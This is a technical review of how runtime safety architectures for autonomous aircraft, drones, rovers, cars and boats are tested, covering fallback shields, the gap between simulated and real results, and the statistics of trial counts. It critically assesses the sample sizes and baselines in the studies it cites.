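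An AI pilot can fly the VISTA, but none did in these tests. A human trying to break a limit for half a minute is a demanding test, but a neural network might fail differently, for instance by alternating its commands many times a second. A system that failed one time in ten would also pass 14 tests in a row nearly a quarter of the time. Singletary is co-founder and chief executive of 3Laws, which turns this kind of research into products, so it would be valuable for an outside team to repeat the tests.

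### Drones: a fast stop, and a slow computer

The team had earlier applied the same method to a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors. The fallback stops the drone some distance inside a box-shaped geofence. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* reports that the drone stopped from over 100 km/h outdoors without crossing the fence, again with a human pilot as the primary controller. This is a much harder test of the fallback than a slow indoor flight, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A drone that needs 12.5 m to brake from 10 m/s needs 96 m from 100 km/h at the same braking. But the account gives neither the number of flights nor a baseline, so it shows only that the method can work at this speed.

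By contrast, Desai and colleagues tested their drone software for many hours, but nearly all of their reported results come from simulation. The software contains three Simplex pairs, each with its own monitor and fallback. The first guards the route planner, into which the team deliberately put bugs so that some routes ran through obstacles. The second guards the controller that follows the route. The third watches the battery. It subtracts the most charge the drone could use before the monitor can act from the charge remaining, and lands the drone if the result would not be enough for a landing.

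The drone flew about 1,500 km between randomly chosen points in a model city over 104 simulated hours. The 34 crashes from late fallbacks therefore amount to about one every three hours, or every 44 km. The architecture failed in 24% of the 143 cases where it had to act, or in 31% of 109 cases if the fallbacks' 109 interventions already include the crashes. The primary controllers were in charge more than 96% of the time, and Desai and colleagues conclude from this that the architecture ensures safety without sacrificing performance. The crash count does not support their claim of safety for the software as they ran it.

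The simulation also made the monitors' task easier because the obstacles stood still, the software knew all of them in advance, there was no wind, and the team assumed that the position estimates were accurate. The trials therefore tested timing thoroughly but tested detection only under ideal conditions. The 96% figure shows that the fallbacks seldom flew the drone, but it doesn't measure how many of their interventions were unnecessary. The team did not report a matching 104 hours without the architecture, though it showed separately that the standard controller alone could overshoot its path at high speed and hit obstacles. It also flew the software on a real 3DR Iris drone but did not report how many flights it made.

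### A shield around a learned pilot

*Aero-VPA* (Lee, November 2026) addresses much of what Desai and colleagues left open, though again only in simulation. In it, a neural network flies a drone through a forest using a single forward-facing camera that also measures depth. The first version learned by imitating an expert planner. It matched the expert's commands on recorded flights to within 0.02 m/s, so it would have looked nearly perfect in tests on recorded data alone, but it completed none of 60 simulated missions. The network had learned to repeat its previous command. This is nearly always right in a recording, because the expert's next command resembles the last one, but a drone that steers itself this way never corrects its drift.

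After further training, the best network still crashed in most missions, so Lee added a shield between the network and the motors. The shield stores the positions of obstacles the camera has detected for 15 seconds, because the camera covers only 73° and the drone often moves sideways. It limits the drone's speed towards each stored position to the smaller of $1.5h$ and $\sqrt{6h}$ metres per second, where $h$ is the distance to that position in metres minus 0.55. A drone 2.55 m from a tree may approach it at up to 3 m/s, and at 1.05 m the limit falls to 0.75 m/s. The shield also restricts movement in directions the camera does not cover. If the drone gets too close to something, it backs up along the path it has just flown.

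Lee then flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield, in 36 forests that the network had not seen in training:

| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 38 (21.1%) | 94 (52.2%) |
| Crash | 130 (72.2%) | 40 (22.2%) |
| Ran out of time | 5 (2.8%) | 42 (23.3%) |

The pairing makes this a much stronger comparison than two separate sets of flights. Sixty-eight missions succeeded only with the shield and 12 only without it. If the shield made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about once in eight billion trials. The shield also raised the success rates of five other versions of the network by 30 to 34 percentage points. Lee used 36 of the 180 missions to revise the shield, but the result on the other 144 was almost the same.

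The shield's drawback is that some missions ran out of time. Some of these would otherwise have ended in a crash, so a timeout is often an improvement. But the 12 missions that only the unshielded drone completed suggest that the shield sometimes prevented a success. Some of those 12 may reflect random variation between flights.

In trials of the shield's first version on 36 missions, the drone crashed 11 times, and the shield was flying it in 10 of those crashes. Eight of the 10 were collisions with trees beside or behind the camera, because the fallback moved the drone into places it could not see. A revised shield backed up more slowly and applied its own speed limits as it did so. On the same missions, the drone then crashed nine times, seven of them while the shield was flying. Unlike stopping in mid-air, any fallback that moves the machine requires it to perceive its surroundings, and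 that perception can fail too.

In the same study, the network's own monitor failed to detect impending crashes. It compared five predictions of what the drone would perceive next and braked when they disagreed too much. In a separate set of 36 unshielded missions, the drone crashed 27 times, and the monitor was not braking the drone in the last second before any of these crashes. A plausible reason is that disagreement between predictions measures how unfamiliar a scene is, and a tree straight ahead is a familiar sight in a forest.

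Lee's trials cover all four parts of a validation to some degree, which is rare. However, the drone averaged little more than 1 m/s among stationary trees, and the shield has no formal guarantee. Lee works for SLING AI, the company that released the network, but has published the code, the trained networks and the record of every mission, so others can check the counts.

### A pendulum and a rover that isolate the learned part

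Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) address the problem of late fallbacks in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*. They divided one computer into two virtual machines with a hypervisor, a thin layer of software that gives each its own processor cores, memory and devices. The neural network runs in one machine, and the monitor, the fallback and the connection to the motors are in the other. A network that freezes or is taken over by an attacker therefore cannot reach the motors directly.

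The team first tried this on a rotary pendulum, a rod that a motor must keep balanced upright. The monitor computes a quadratic measure of instability, $x^{\top}Px$, where $x$ contains the angles and speeds and $P$ is a fixed matrix. As long as the value is below 1, a simple controller can bring the rod back upright. The monitor switches to that controller when the value reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it has dropped to 0.1, which prevents rapid switching. When someone gave the rod a strong push, the network began to lose control of the rod, and the simple controller recovered it.

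In 10,000 measurements, the trip from the monitor's side to the network and back took up to 3.976 milliseconds, almost the entire 4-millisecond control period. The monitor also checks that the network's commands are fresh, so an occasional late answer should cause an intervention rather than a fall. The team acknowledges that the monitor cannot guarantee recovery, because it checks the current state rather than the state one step ahead. The team left the prediction out because computing time was limited and the problem never arose in its experiments.

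The other machine was an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled rover with a laser scanner and a camera. It drove a 20 m corridor course under the control of a neural network trained in simulation. The monitor used only the laser scanner. As the rover approached an obstacle, the architecture first capped its speed at 1.5 m/s, then at 1 m/s, and finally stopped it until a person gave permission to continue. Nesti and colleagues report three tests of this arrangement:

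- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the rover's top speed of 3 m/s and sent it towards a wall. The speed limits brought it to a stop in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover, and the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scan.
- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover weaved, but the limits slowed it near the walls and it finished the course.

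Nesti and colleagues do not say how many times they ran each test, and they report no comparison without the monitor. The tests with the wall and the box are fair checks of timing and of the fallback, since the rover was real and the polished floor made it slide. The attack is a weaker test because the team wrote it and concedes that it may not be a proper cyberattack. They report no attempt to break through the hypervisor from the network's side, though the architecture depends on the isolation the hypervisor provides. Three members of the team hold positions at or shares in Accelerat, the company that makes the hypervisor.

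The need to avoid needless interventions also shaped the rover's design. The corridor was about 2 m wide, and cautious limits at the sides would have stopped the rover constantly. The team therefore made the side limits smaller, reasoning that the network never commands more than 1 m/s. This makes the monitor depend on the controller it is meant to guard staying within that speed. The simulated attack broke this assumption by allowing 2 m/s. The rover did not collide with anything, but the wall test that validated the limits had covered only the front.

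### Designs still waiting for physical tests

Burak Oktenli of Georgetown University has designed a related family of architectures for a rover, a drone and a maritime surveillance system. They reduce the machine's authority in steps as its sensors become less trustworthy. Software combines the evidence from all sensors into a trust score $\tau$ between 0 and 1, with a method that can represent ignorance separately from doubt. It then computes an authority value

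$$A=A_{\text{base}}\times G(\tau)\times D(\Delta\tau)\times\tau$$

in which $G$ is a gate that depends on trust and $D$ damps the response to changes in it. At the top level the rover may use its full speed, at the next 50%, then 25% while it returns home, and at the bottom its motors are off. Authority drops when trust falls below 0.6 but rises again only above 0.8, so that a sensor under attack cannot regain the system's confidence too easily.

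*Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, Oktenli's research proposal to the US defence research agency DARPA, contains the best-known result. In 350 simulated runs across seven kinds of attack, 3.4% of actions were unsafe with this architecture, compared with 18.7% with Simplex switching and 42.3% with a simple threshold. These are probably percentages of actions rather than runs, because no whole number of runs out of 350 gives 18.7%. Actions within a run depend on one another, so the evidence is weaker than a large number of actions would suggest.

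The definition of an unsafe action matters even more. For the physical trials, the proposal defines it as a command that exceeds the speed or turn rate allowed at the current level of authority. If the simulations used the same definition, they judged rival architectures by limits taken from the architecture under test. A Simplex controller driving at 80% of full speed on an empty floor would then be counted as acting unsafely whenever Oktenli's software would have set the limit at 50%. Counting collisions instead would avoid this problem. A fairer comparison would also include a rival that reduces authority in stages, as Cofer's taxiing aircraft does.

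Oktenli probably wrote the architecture, the attacks and the two baselines. The proposal does not name who programmed the attacks or the baselines, but it presents the simulations as part of Oktenli's independent work, and the rover's project page describes all its files as Oktenli's original work. Someone who wrote all three would know what the architecture can detect and would have little reason to spend weeks improving a baseline.

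Oktenli's *Authority-Governed Assured Autonomy Rover Testbed* (March 2026) presents a rover design that runs the autonomy software on a Raspberry Pi 5 and uses a separate microcontroller, an ESP32, as the safety controller. The whole machine should cost under $500. In spring 2026, its physical tests were still planned. The project page lists seven experiments of at least 30 trials each, with the hardware still being bought and assembled. The DARPA proposal calls the rover operational but also presents its 75 physical trials as future work.

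The proposal states in advance what results would count against it. One hypothesis is that the rate of unsafe actions on the rover will be at most three times the simulated rate. Since the simulated rate is 3.4%, a rate of up to 10.2% on the rover would count as a success. This standard is lenient, but few of the other teams set any figure before testing.

*Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (Oktenli, 2026) reports 250 runs of a drone in a browser-based simulation with five kinds of disruption, including false satellite positions and lost radio links. The software detected a collapse of trust within 200 milliseconds and changed the level of authority in about 150. These times come from a simulated clock, so they describe the software's logic rather than the speed of any onboard computer, and they could not reveal late execution.

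### Comparing the results

| Test | Trials | Baseline | Result | What it exercised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, real F-16 | 14 test points | None reported | All passed, with brief g overshoots | Timing, fallback, detection of known limits |
| *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, real quadrotor | Not stated | None reported | Stopped from over 100 km/h | Timing, fallback |
| Desai and colleagues, simulated drone | 104 hours | Partial, on one route | 109 failures averted, 34 crashes | Mainly timing |
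| Lee, simulated drone | 180 paired missions | Same missions, no shield | Crashes fell from 130 to 40 | All four, in part |
| Nesti and colleagues, real pendulum and rover | Not stated | None reported | Recovered or stopped in each reported test | Timing, fallback |
| Oktenli, simulated runs for the rover design | 350 runs | Simplex and threshold | 3.4% unsafe actions, against 18.7% and 42.3% | Detection of sensor faults |
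| Oktenli, simulated drone | 250 runs | None stated | Trust collapse detected within 200 ms | Detection of sensor faults |

Papers on tests of real machines report almost no failures, while Desai and colleagues and Lee report dozens from long simulated campaigns. A short series of demonstrations gives rare failures little chance to appear, and both simulated campaigns sent the machine to many places that nobody had chosen by hand, so the difference does not show that the architectures on real machines are better. The failures were also the most useful results of the simulated campaigns, because the late fallbacks pointed to the operating system and the collisions behind the camera led Lee to redesign the shield.

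Needless interventions remain the least studied part. None of these teams studied them as directly as the developers of the F-16's ground-collision system did.

### Boats and the rules of the sea

In all these tests, engineers could express the limit as a number, such as the position of a fence or the distance to a wall. For a boat among other vessels, the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) set out much of what counts as safe behaviour. These rules were written in 1972 for mariners who would use judgement, and a pass-or-fail test needs thresholds in place of that judgement.

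A tester must first decide which rule applies. When two power-driven vessels meet head-on, both must turn to starboard (right). When they cross, the vessel with the other on its starboard side must keep clear, and the second vessel must hold its course and speed. The rules define a head-on meeting as one on "reciprocal or nearly reciprocal courses" but give no angle. If one tester counts anything within 5° as head-on and another uses 15°, the same boat on the same course can have different duties in the two tests.

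The vessel that must keep clear has to take early and substantial action. Testers often start from the closest point of approach, the smallest distance that two vessels will reach if neither changes course. Let $r$ be the other vessel's position relative to the boat and $v$ its relative velocity. The closest approach comes after a time $t$ at a distance $d$:

$$t=-\frac{r\cdot v}{|v|^2},\qquad d=|r+vt|$$

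Suppose a boat is heading north at 5 m/s, and a ship is heading west at the same speed from a point 1,000 m east and 1,100 m north of the boat. If neither turns, they will pass 71 m apart after 210 seconds. The ship is on the boat's starboard side, so the boat must keep clear. If the boat turns 30° to starboard at once, it will pass behind the ship at a distance of about 450 m. If it waits 150 seconds before making the same turn, the distance will be about 180 m.

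If the test required a minimum separation of 50 m, the boat would pass without turning. If it required 100 m, both turns would pass, even though the later one starts when the ship is only 430 m away. By then, an officer on the ship's bridge would have spent two and a half minutes unsure whether the boat had detected the ship. Adding a deadline for the turn solves this case, but the deadline is another arbitrary number, and the right value depends on the size of the vessels, the visibility and the room to manoeuvre.

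The vessel that must hold its course is a harder case. It may act once it becomes apparent that the other vessel is not keeping clear, and it must act once the other vessel can no longer avoid a collision alone, so turning too early or too late breaks the rule. The regulations also allow, and sometimes require, a vessel to depart from them to avoid immediate danger, so a checker that marks every departure as a failure would penalise some good seamanship.

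Testers can count collisions and close approaches automatically, and have experienced mariners judge the manoeuvres without knowing which software produced them. The more the mariners disagree, the less a single verdict can be trusted. In simulation, testers can also gradually add noise to the boat's information about other vessels and see when its behaviour breaks down, which shows how good its sensors have to be.

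The other evidence on boats concerns different problems. The missions on the Charles River exposed delays between computers. Oktenli's maritime design, the *BLADE-MARITIME Governance Node*, is a surveillance system that combines underwater sound, magnetic sensing, radar and ships' broadcast positions. It determines whether a machine may act on this information, and a relay physically blocks any action that isn't allowed. Its results come from simulation and design checks and do not address how a boat should steer around another vessel.

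The usual fallback in a safety architecture is to stop, which can be dangerous at sea. Suppose a ship approaches from a boat's port side and must keep clear. Its crew turns to pass behind the boat, expecting it to hold its course and speed. If the boat's monitor then triggers the fallback, the boat may stop in the ship's new path. A simulation with a scripted ship that never turns would miss this danger, and could even make stopping look safe, because the ship would pass in front of the stopped boat.

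## How often does a simulated result hold on the real vehicle?

A simulated ship that never turns may pass in front of a stopped boat and make stopping look safe. A real crew might have turned to pass behind the boat and hit it. Testers can catch such mistakes by running the same test in simulation and on a real vehicle and checking whether the vehicle gets the same pass or fail result in both.

### Four outcomes and two errors

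A test can pass or fail in simulation and pass or fail on the real vehicle, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts in the table come from *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026). In this experiment, a small wheeled robot called a LeoRover used a camera to steer around a taped track while testers added patches of noise to its images. A run failed if the rover left the track.

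| | Real rover failed | Real rover passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Simulation failed** | Confirmed failure: 58 | False alarm: 3 |
| **Simulation passed** | False confidence: 28 | Confirmed pass: 31 |

The team chose 60 noise patterns, half of which had made the simulated rover fail. It ran each pattern once on the real rover and compared the result with two simulated runs, giving 120 comparisons.

Each type of error has two rates, depending on the denominator. Of the 59 simulated passes, 28 (47%) were false confidence. Those 28 were also 33% of the 86 comparisons in which the real rover failed. An engineer deciding whether to trust a simulated pass needs the 47%, while a test team can use the 33% to see what share of real failures its simulator misses. Likewise, false alarms made up 5% of the simulated failures but occurred in 9% of the comparisons in which the real rover passed, so a paper that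 reports only "the false alarm rate" could mean either.

On these figures, a simulated failure nearly always recurred on the real rover, but a simulated pass predicted a real pass little better than a coin toss would. Some of the 28 cases may reflect a harder physical test rather than an inaccurate simulation. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter bends, which left the rover less room to recover. The two tests also used different rules for deciding when the rover had left the track. The 120 comparisons are also weaker evidence than 120 separate runs would be, because they are based on only 60 physical runs.

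False confidence is usually the more serious error, because a dangerous vehicle can pass testing. False alarms waste engineering time and can also make a safety architecture worse. If engineers tighten a monitor to prevent a crash that happens only in simulation, the monitor will intervene needlessly more often on the real vehicle.

### A small car with two drivers

The direction of the error can depend on the software under test. In their small-car study, Lambertenghi and colleagues tested a DonkeyCar with two software drivers. The end-to-end driver is a single neural network, trained only on real images, that turns camera images into driving commands. The modular driver groups the points from a depth sensor into obstacles, plans a path around them and follows it.

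In the easy scenario, two obstacles stood on straights, where the car could detect them early. In the hard one, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. The third scenario used a different room, with a track, floor and background that were new to the network. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. In the first room, the team ran the real car at least five times per combination and continued until at least four runs had succeeded, which is why one row has eight runs. The team then ran the same number of tests of the other types.

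| Scenario and driver | Real | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, end-to-end | 0 of 5 failed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Easy, modular | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, end-to-end | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard, modular | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room, end-to-end | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 3 of 3 |
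| New room, modular | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not run | 0 of 3 |

The fully simulated tests matched the real car's results in three of the six combinations, and in those three nothing failed in simulation or on the real car. The simulated tests reproduced none of the real car's seven failures, and all five failures they produced were false alarms.

The end-to-end driver's false alarms probably came from the look of the simulated images. Simulated camera images of obstacles scored 0.21 for structural similarity to the real ones, where 1 means identical, while mixed-reality images scored 0.93. The network was trained on real images, so the simulated ones were unlike its training data. The modular driver had the opposite problem, because the simulated depth sensor gave it cleaner data than the real one.

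In the new room, the end-to-end driver failed every real run but passed every simulated one, probably because the simulation did not reproduce the visual changes that confused it. The simulation had previously erred in the opposite direction for this driver, so engineers cannot correct a simulator's results by a fixed amount, even for one driver on one car.

The samples are small, but some of the differences are too large to dismiss as chance. If the end-to-end driver had the same failure rate in simulation and on the real vehicle, a split as complete as 0 of 5 against 5 of 5 would occur about once in 126 experiments. A split at least as uneven as the modular driver's 4 of 8 against 0 of 8 would likewise occur about once in 13, so that result is at most suggestive.

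#### Finding the cause

The modular driver let the team find which part of the simulation was at fault. The team repeated the hard scenario but bypassed the depth sensor and gave the planner the obstacles' true positions. The planning, the steering and the car stayed the same. If the real car had failed because it steered or braked differently from the simulated car, it should have kept failing. The real car passed all eight runs, and so did the simulated car. The typical gap between the real and simulated paths also shrank from 1.37 m to 0.25 m.

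Perception therefore caused the failures. The real sensor detected the obstacles too late, while the simulated one detected them in time. The experiment does not show that the steering and braking errors are harmless. They might matter at higher speeds or combined with late detection, and eight passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 37%. The team could not repeat the test on the end-to-end driver, which has no separate perception stage to bypass.

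Some large errors in the simulator did not affect the verdict. The simulated car's turning radius was 45% smaller than the real car's on left turns but only 14% smaller on right turns, perhaps because the simulator was calibrated using right turns. Vehicle-in-the-loop tests removed this error by using the real car, yet the end-to-end driver still failed all five runs in the hard scenario. A team that fixed the simulator's largest errors first might therefore have spent months on the steering model without changing the verdict.

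A monitor that relied on the same simulated sensor would also detect obstacles too early, so its fallback would start with more room than on the real vehicle.

#### How far to trust the mixed-reality match

Mixed reality matched the real failure counts in all six combinations. With the modular driver in the hard scenario, the car also hit the same obstacle as in the real runs, though it left the lane at slightly different points. The two vehicle-in-the-loop failures happened elsewhere on the track, so although that test type got part of the count right, its failures may have had different causes from the real ones.

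The match is good evidence for mixed reality, but weaker than it looks. Four failures in eight runs are compatible with any true failure rate between 16% and 84%, so two identical counts can come from very different rates. The obstacles in the mixed-reality tests were also virtual, so it is slightly surprising that the tests reproduced a failure caused by late detection, and the match may be partly luck.

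Even the real runs left out the delays of an onboard computer. A neural network may also behave differently once engineers have converted and compressed it to run on a vehicle's limited hardware, according to practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test autonomous vehicles.

### A full-size car and a hesitating pedestrian

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, had earlier compared simulation with tests of a full-size car. Their Lincoln MKZ ran Apollo, an open-source driving system, at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. In the scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road as the pedestrian.

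The team first simulated 1,294 versions of this encounter, varying when the pedestrian set off, how far they walked before hesitating and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 m of each other, which happened in 2% of the simulated runs. The team then picked seven versions to try on the track: two that were unsafe in simulation, three that were safe but close to unsafe ones, and two that were safe with safe neighbours.

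| Verdict in simulation | Track runs | Same verdict on the track | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) | 24% to 91% |
| Safe | 15 | 14 (93.3%) | 68% to 99.8% |

The intervals are exact binomial intervals. The lower limit of 24% means that if only about a quarter of simulated failures were real, about one in 40 campaigns of eight runs would still confirm five or more. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but the 23 runs came from only seven versions of one scenario, so the true uncertainty is larger. The study cannot show whether most simulated failures are real.

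The results do show that simulation was useful for choosing tests. Of the eight runs that simulation had marked as unsafe, five were unsafe on the track, compared with one of the other 15. If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance in fewer than one in 100 campaigns. Finding the failures by trial and error on the track would have taken a lot of labour, because about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

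Using the same numbers to judge safety is much riskier, because passes were so common. If the two percentages held for all 1,294 simulated versions, about 16 of the 26 simulated failures and about 85 of the 1,268 simulated passes would fail on the real vehicle. Simulation would then have missed more than 80% of the unsafe versions, even though about 93% of its passes were correct. The 85 is probably far too high, since ten of the 15 track runs used versions that the team had chosen for being close to failure. But when failures are rare, even a small error rate among the passes can mean that simulation misses most of them.

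The percentages are also sensitive to the distance limit. In one of the five confirmed failures, the car came within 2.44 m of the pedestrian, so a limit of 2.4 m instead of 2.5 m would have lowered the confirmed share from 62.5% to 50%. The only simulated pass that proved unsafe on the real car came within 1.94 m, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. That simulated distance was larger than the one for one of the two versions chosen as clearly safe, so a wide margin in simulation did not guarantee a safe run.

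A version can also be unsafe both in simulation and on the track, but for different reasons. In one version that had been unsafe in simulation, the car hit the dummy on the first track run because its perception software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. On the second run, the car detected the dummy but came too close because its planner alternated between yielding and overtaking. Engineers who had found and fixed the planning fault in simulation could have recorded the version as solved, and the car could still have hit the dummy on the track.

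*SimVerity* (2026) examines when an agent's success in simulation carries over to physical deployment. It describes scenario-by-scenario comparison on a test track as the closest precedent for its own comparison of verdicts.

### Simulators that disagree, and runs that don't repeat

Testers can compare a simulator with another simulator before comparing it with reality. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) ran 592 scenarios in pairs of simulators, one simple and one detailed. The simple ones approximate the car's motion and can supply the exact positions of other road users. The detailed ones model the car's physics and, in one of the two pairs, its laser scanner. Both simulators in a pair ran the same driving software. Their verdicts agreed in 78.5% of the scenarios for Autoware Mini, a complete driving system, and in 62.3% for FrenetiX, a motion planner.

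Even these figures overstate how closely the simulators agree. Most of the agreement was on passes, and both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios. Each simulator's failure rate can be calculated from the error rates in the paper, and two unrelated sets of verdicts with those rates would agree about 78% and 67% of the time by chance. Knowing one simulator's verdict was therefore almost no help in predicting the other's. Agreement may be better in ordinary traffic, because many of the scenarios came from a search for dangerous situations, where a small difference between simulators is most likely to change the result.

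According to the paper's text, the simple simulators missed failures more often than they reported false ones, but its error rates imply the opposite, so it is unclear which error is more common. Either way, searching with simple simulators alone was a poor way to find failures. In a scenario where another car cuts in, each search with the simple simulator ran about 610 tests and found no failures that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches with the detailed simulator found about 129 failures in 320 tests.

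Sorokin and colleagues trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would agree on a scenario. If it predicted agreement, they ran the scenario in the simple simulator, and otherwise they ran it in the detailed one. This method found about twice as many failures as using the detailed simulator alone for the same length of time. But when the team took a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the simple simulator and reran them in the detailed one, 20% of the emergency-braking tests and 16% of the tests with FrenetiX failed.

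None of these tests used a real car, so the detailed simulator served as the reference but was not itself checked against one. Lambertenghi and colleagues note in their review that agreement between simulators does not establish that they match physical outcomes. For example, two simulators that both model dry asphalt can give the same braking distance, which would be wrong in the rain.

A simulator may produce different results when a test is repeated with the same settings. Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing from the track and keeping the settings identical. They compared the car's trajectories using the Skorokhod distance, which measures the largest mismatch between two trajectories and counts a metre in position the same as a second in timing. The real and simulated drives differed by 5 to 11 on this scale, and the repeated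 simulations differed from one another by 1.1 to 3.7. In one case, the distance between simulations was about two-thirds of the distance between the simulations and the real drive.

The simulator was deterministic, so the variation came from Apollo or from the link between the two programs, where message timing varies from run to run. In the rover experiment, 61 of the 120 runs failed in simulation. Since every noise pattern ran twice and 61 is odd, at least one pattern must have failed once and passed once.

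Results on real vehicles also vary between runs of the same test. One version of the pedestrian test was unsafe in two track runs and safe in the other two. In another version, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 m to 14.4 m over five runs. Part of this variation came from the equipment, because a team member had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out.

Some disagreement between single runs is therefore unavoidable, even with a perfect simulator. If a test fails with probability $p$ in simulation and $q$ in reality, and the runs are independent, the two verdicts differ with probability

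$$p(1-q)+q(1-p)$$

When $p$ and $q$ are both 10%, there is no reality gap in the failure rate, but 18% of the pairs will disagree. When both are 50%, half of the pairs will disagree. To separate this noise from a real gap, testers have to repeat the same test several times in simulation and on the real vehicle and compare the failure rates, as the small-car study did. The rover experiment ran each pattern only once on the real machine, so its results cannot show how many of its 28 cases of false confidence were due to chance.

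### What 235 studies measured

These experiments are unusual in reporting pass/fail results from both simulation and physical tests. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies on the reality gap in automated driving and found that 94% report some form of validation or measurement. This broad category includes studies that compare simulated images with real ones without letting any software drive. Only 132 studies compare simulation with reality directly or under matched conditions, and only eight report a pass/fail rate or how often the automated system disengaged.

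The review sorts the most relevant metrics into four families: what the sensors perceive, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and safety outcomes such as collisions. Sixty-one studies use metrics from at least two families, nine from at least three, and three from all four. A study that uses metrics from only one family can show that a simulated image or braking curve is accurate, but it cannot trace how a sensor error leads to a crash.

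Measuring several families does not establish that connection either, because a study can report an image-similarity score and a collision rate side by side without testing whether one affects the other. To establish it, a study must show that a difference in sensor data changes what the driving system does, and that the change in behaviour is large enough to alter the verdict. The review could not determine how many studies show both. The small-car study did so for one failure, by replacing the sensor's output and changing nothing else.

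The size of a discrepancy is a poor guide to its importance. In the geofence example, a 0.15-second error in the delay carried a drone over the fence, but a visibly crude image may not affect a driving system that relies on a laser scanner. The practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* likewise judge a simulator's fidelity by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose.

Some measures also carry over to the real vehicle better than others. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compared a real vehicle with 98 simulated runs. The geometry of the path transferred directly, but measures such as the rate of turning did so only after the team corrected for speed. The real vehicle peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. Because the rate of turning on a given curve is proportional to speed, the simulated vehicle would turn about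 2.3 times as fast at those speeds. The simulated body also barely rolled even when the sideways forces were high, which suggests that its suspension was too stiff, a fault that correcting for speed would not remove.

Most of the studies in the review, 179 of the 235, try to reduce the reality gap. They typically show that a new method makes a simulation more realistic, but not whether the remaining gap is small enough to trust its pass/fail results. Fifteen of the studies that only propose such a method don't evaluate its effect. Outsiders can seldom check the results, because 80% of the 235 studies released no code, data or other material. Lambertenghi and colleagues call for shared sets of paired runs that report all four outcomes and separate routine scenarios from those close to the pass/fail boundary. Readers would then be less likely to mistake an overall agreement rate dominated by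 easy passes, like the one in *SimFusion*, for accuracy.

### Drones and boats

The review covers only road vehicles, so its counts don't show how common matched tests are in the air or at sea. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) describes Surrealist, a tool for drones that takes the log of a real flight and searches for a simulated scene in which the drone behaves the same way. It then alters the scene step by step to make it more dangerous. In simulation, this exposed previously unknown failures. Engineers at ANYbotics, a robotics company, adapted the tool for a four-legged robot and now use it as a check before each software release.

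Starting from a real flight makes the altered scenes more likely to be realistic, but it guarantees that the simulation matches reality only for that flight. If Surrealist moves an obstacle two metres and the simulated drone crashes, that could still be a false alarm. A drone that survives every altered scene in simulation could also crash in a real one, because a simulator that is accurate for the original flight may be wrong for a tighter turn. Checking either result would require real flights through the altered scenes, with soft or virtual obstacles to limit the damage.

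For boats, the four-corner test by Gezer and colleagues measured errors but did not class the results as pass or fail. The model ship's position error was 0.062 m in simulation and 0.180 m in the basin. Whether this difference amounts to false confidence depends on the limit a tester chooses. With a limit of 0.10 m, the ship would pass in simulation but fail in the basin. With a limit of 0.25 m, it would pass in both, and the simulated result would appear to hold.

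## How many trials would show that an architecture is safe?

Trials on a real vehicle avoid the reality gap, but a series of successes may still be luck. Testers can calculate the highest failure rate at which an architecture would still have a fair chance of producing the results they saw.

### The limit after trials without a failure

Suppose an architecture fails each trial with probability $p$, and the trials are independent. It passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. By convention, testers rule out any $p$ for which this probability is below 5%. Setting $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives the highest failure rate they cannot rule out:

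$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is a rounded value of $-\ln 0.05$, which is 2.996.

| Trials, all passed | The failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

After 14 successful test points, the F-16 system's failure rate could therefore still be nearly 20%. If all 30 trials that Oktenli plans for each rover experiment succeeded, the failure rate could still be nearly 10%. With one failure in the 30, it could be as high as 15%.

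Testers call this limit a 95% confidence bound because an architecture that fails more often than the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing every trial. It does not mean that an architecture that passes has a 95% chance of being better than the limit. If engineers tested 100 architectures that each failed 20% of the time, about four would pass 14 trials in a row, and all four would be unsafe.

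For a machine that operates continuously, testing is measured in hours instead of trials. To show with 95% confidence that harm occurs less than once in a million hours, a team needs about three million hours without harm. One vehicle running day and night would take about 342 years to accumulate them, and 100 vehicles would take about 3.4 years.

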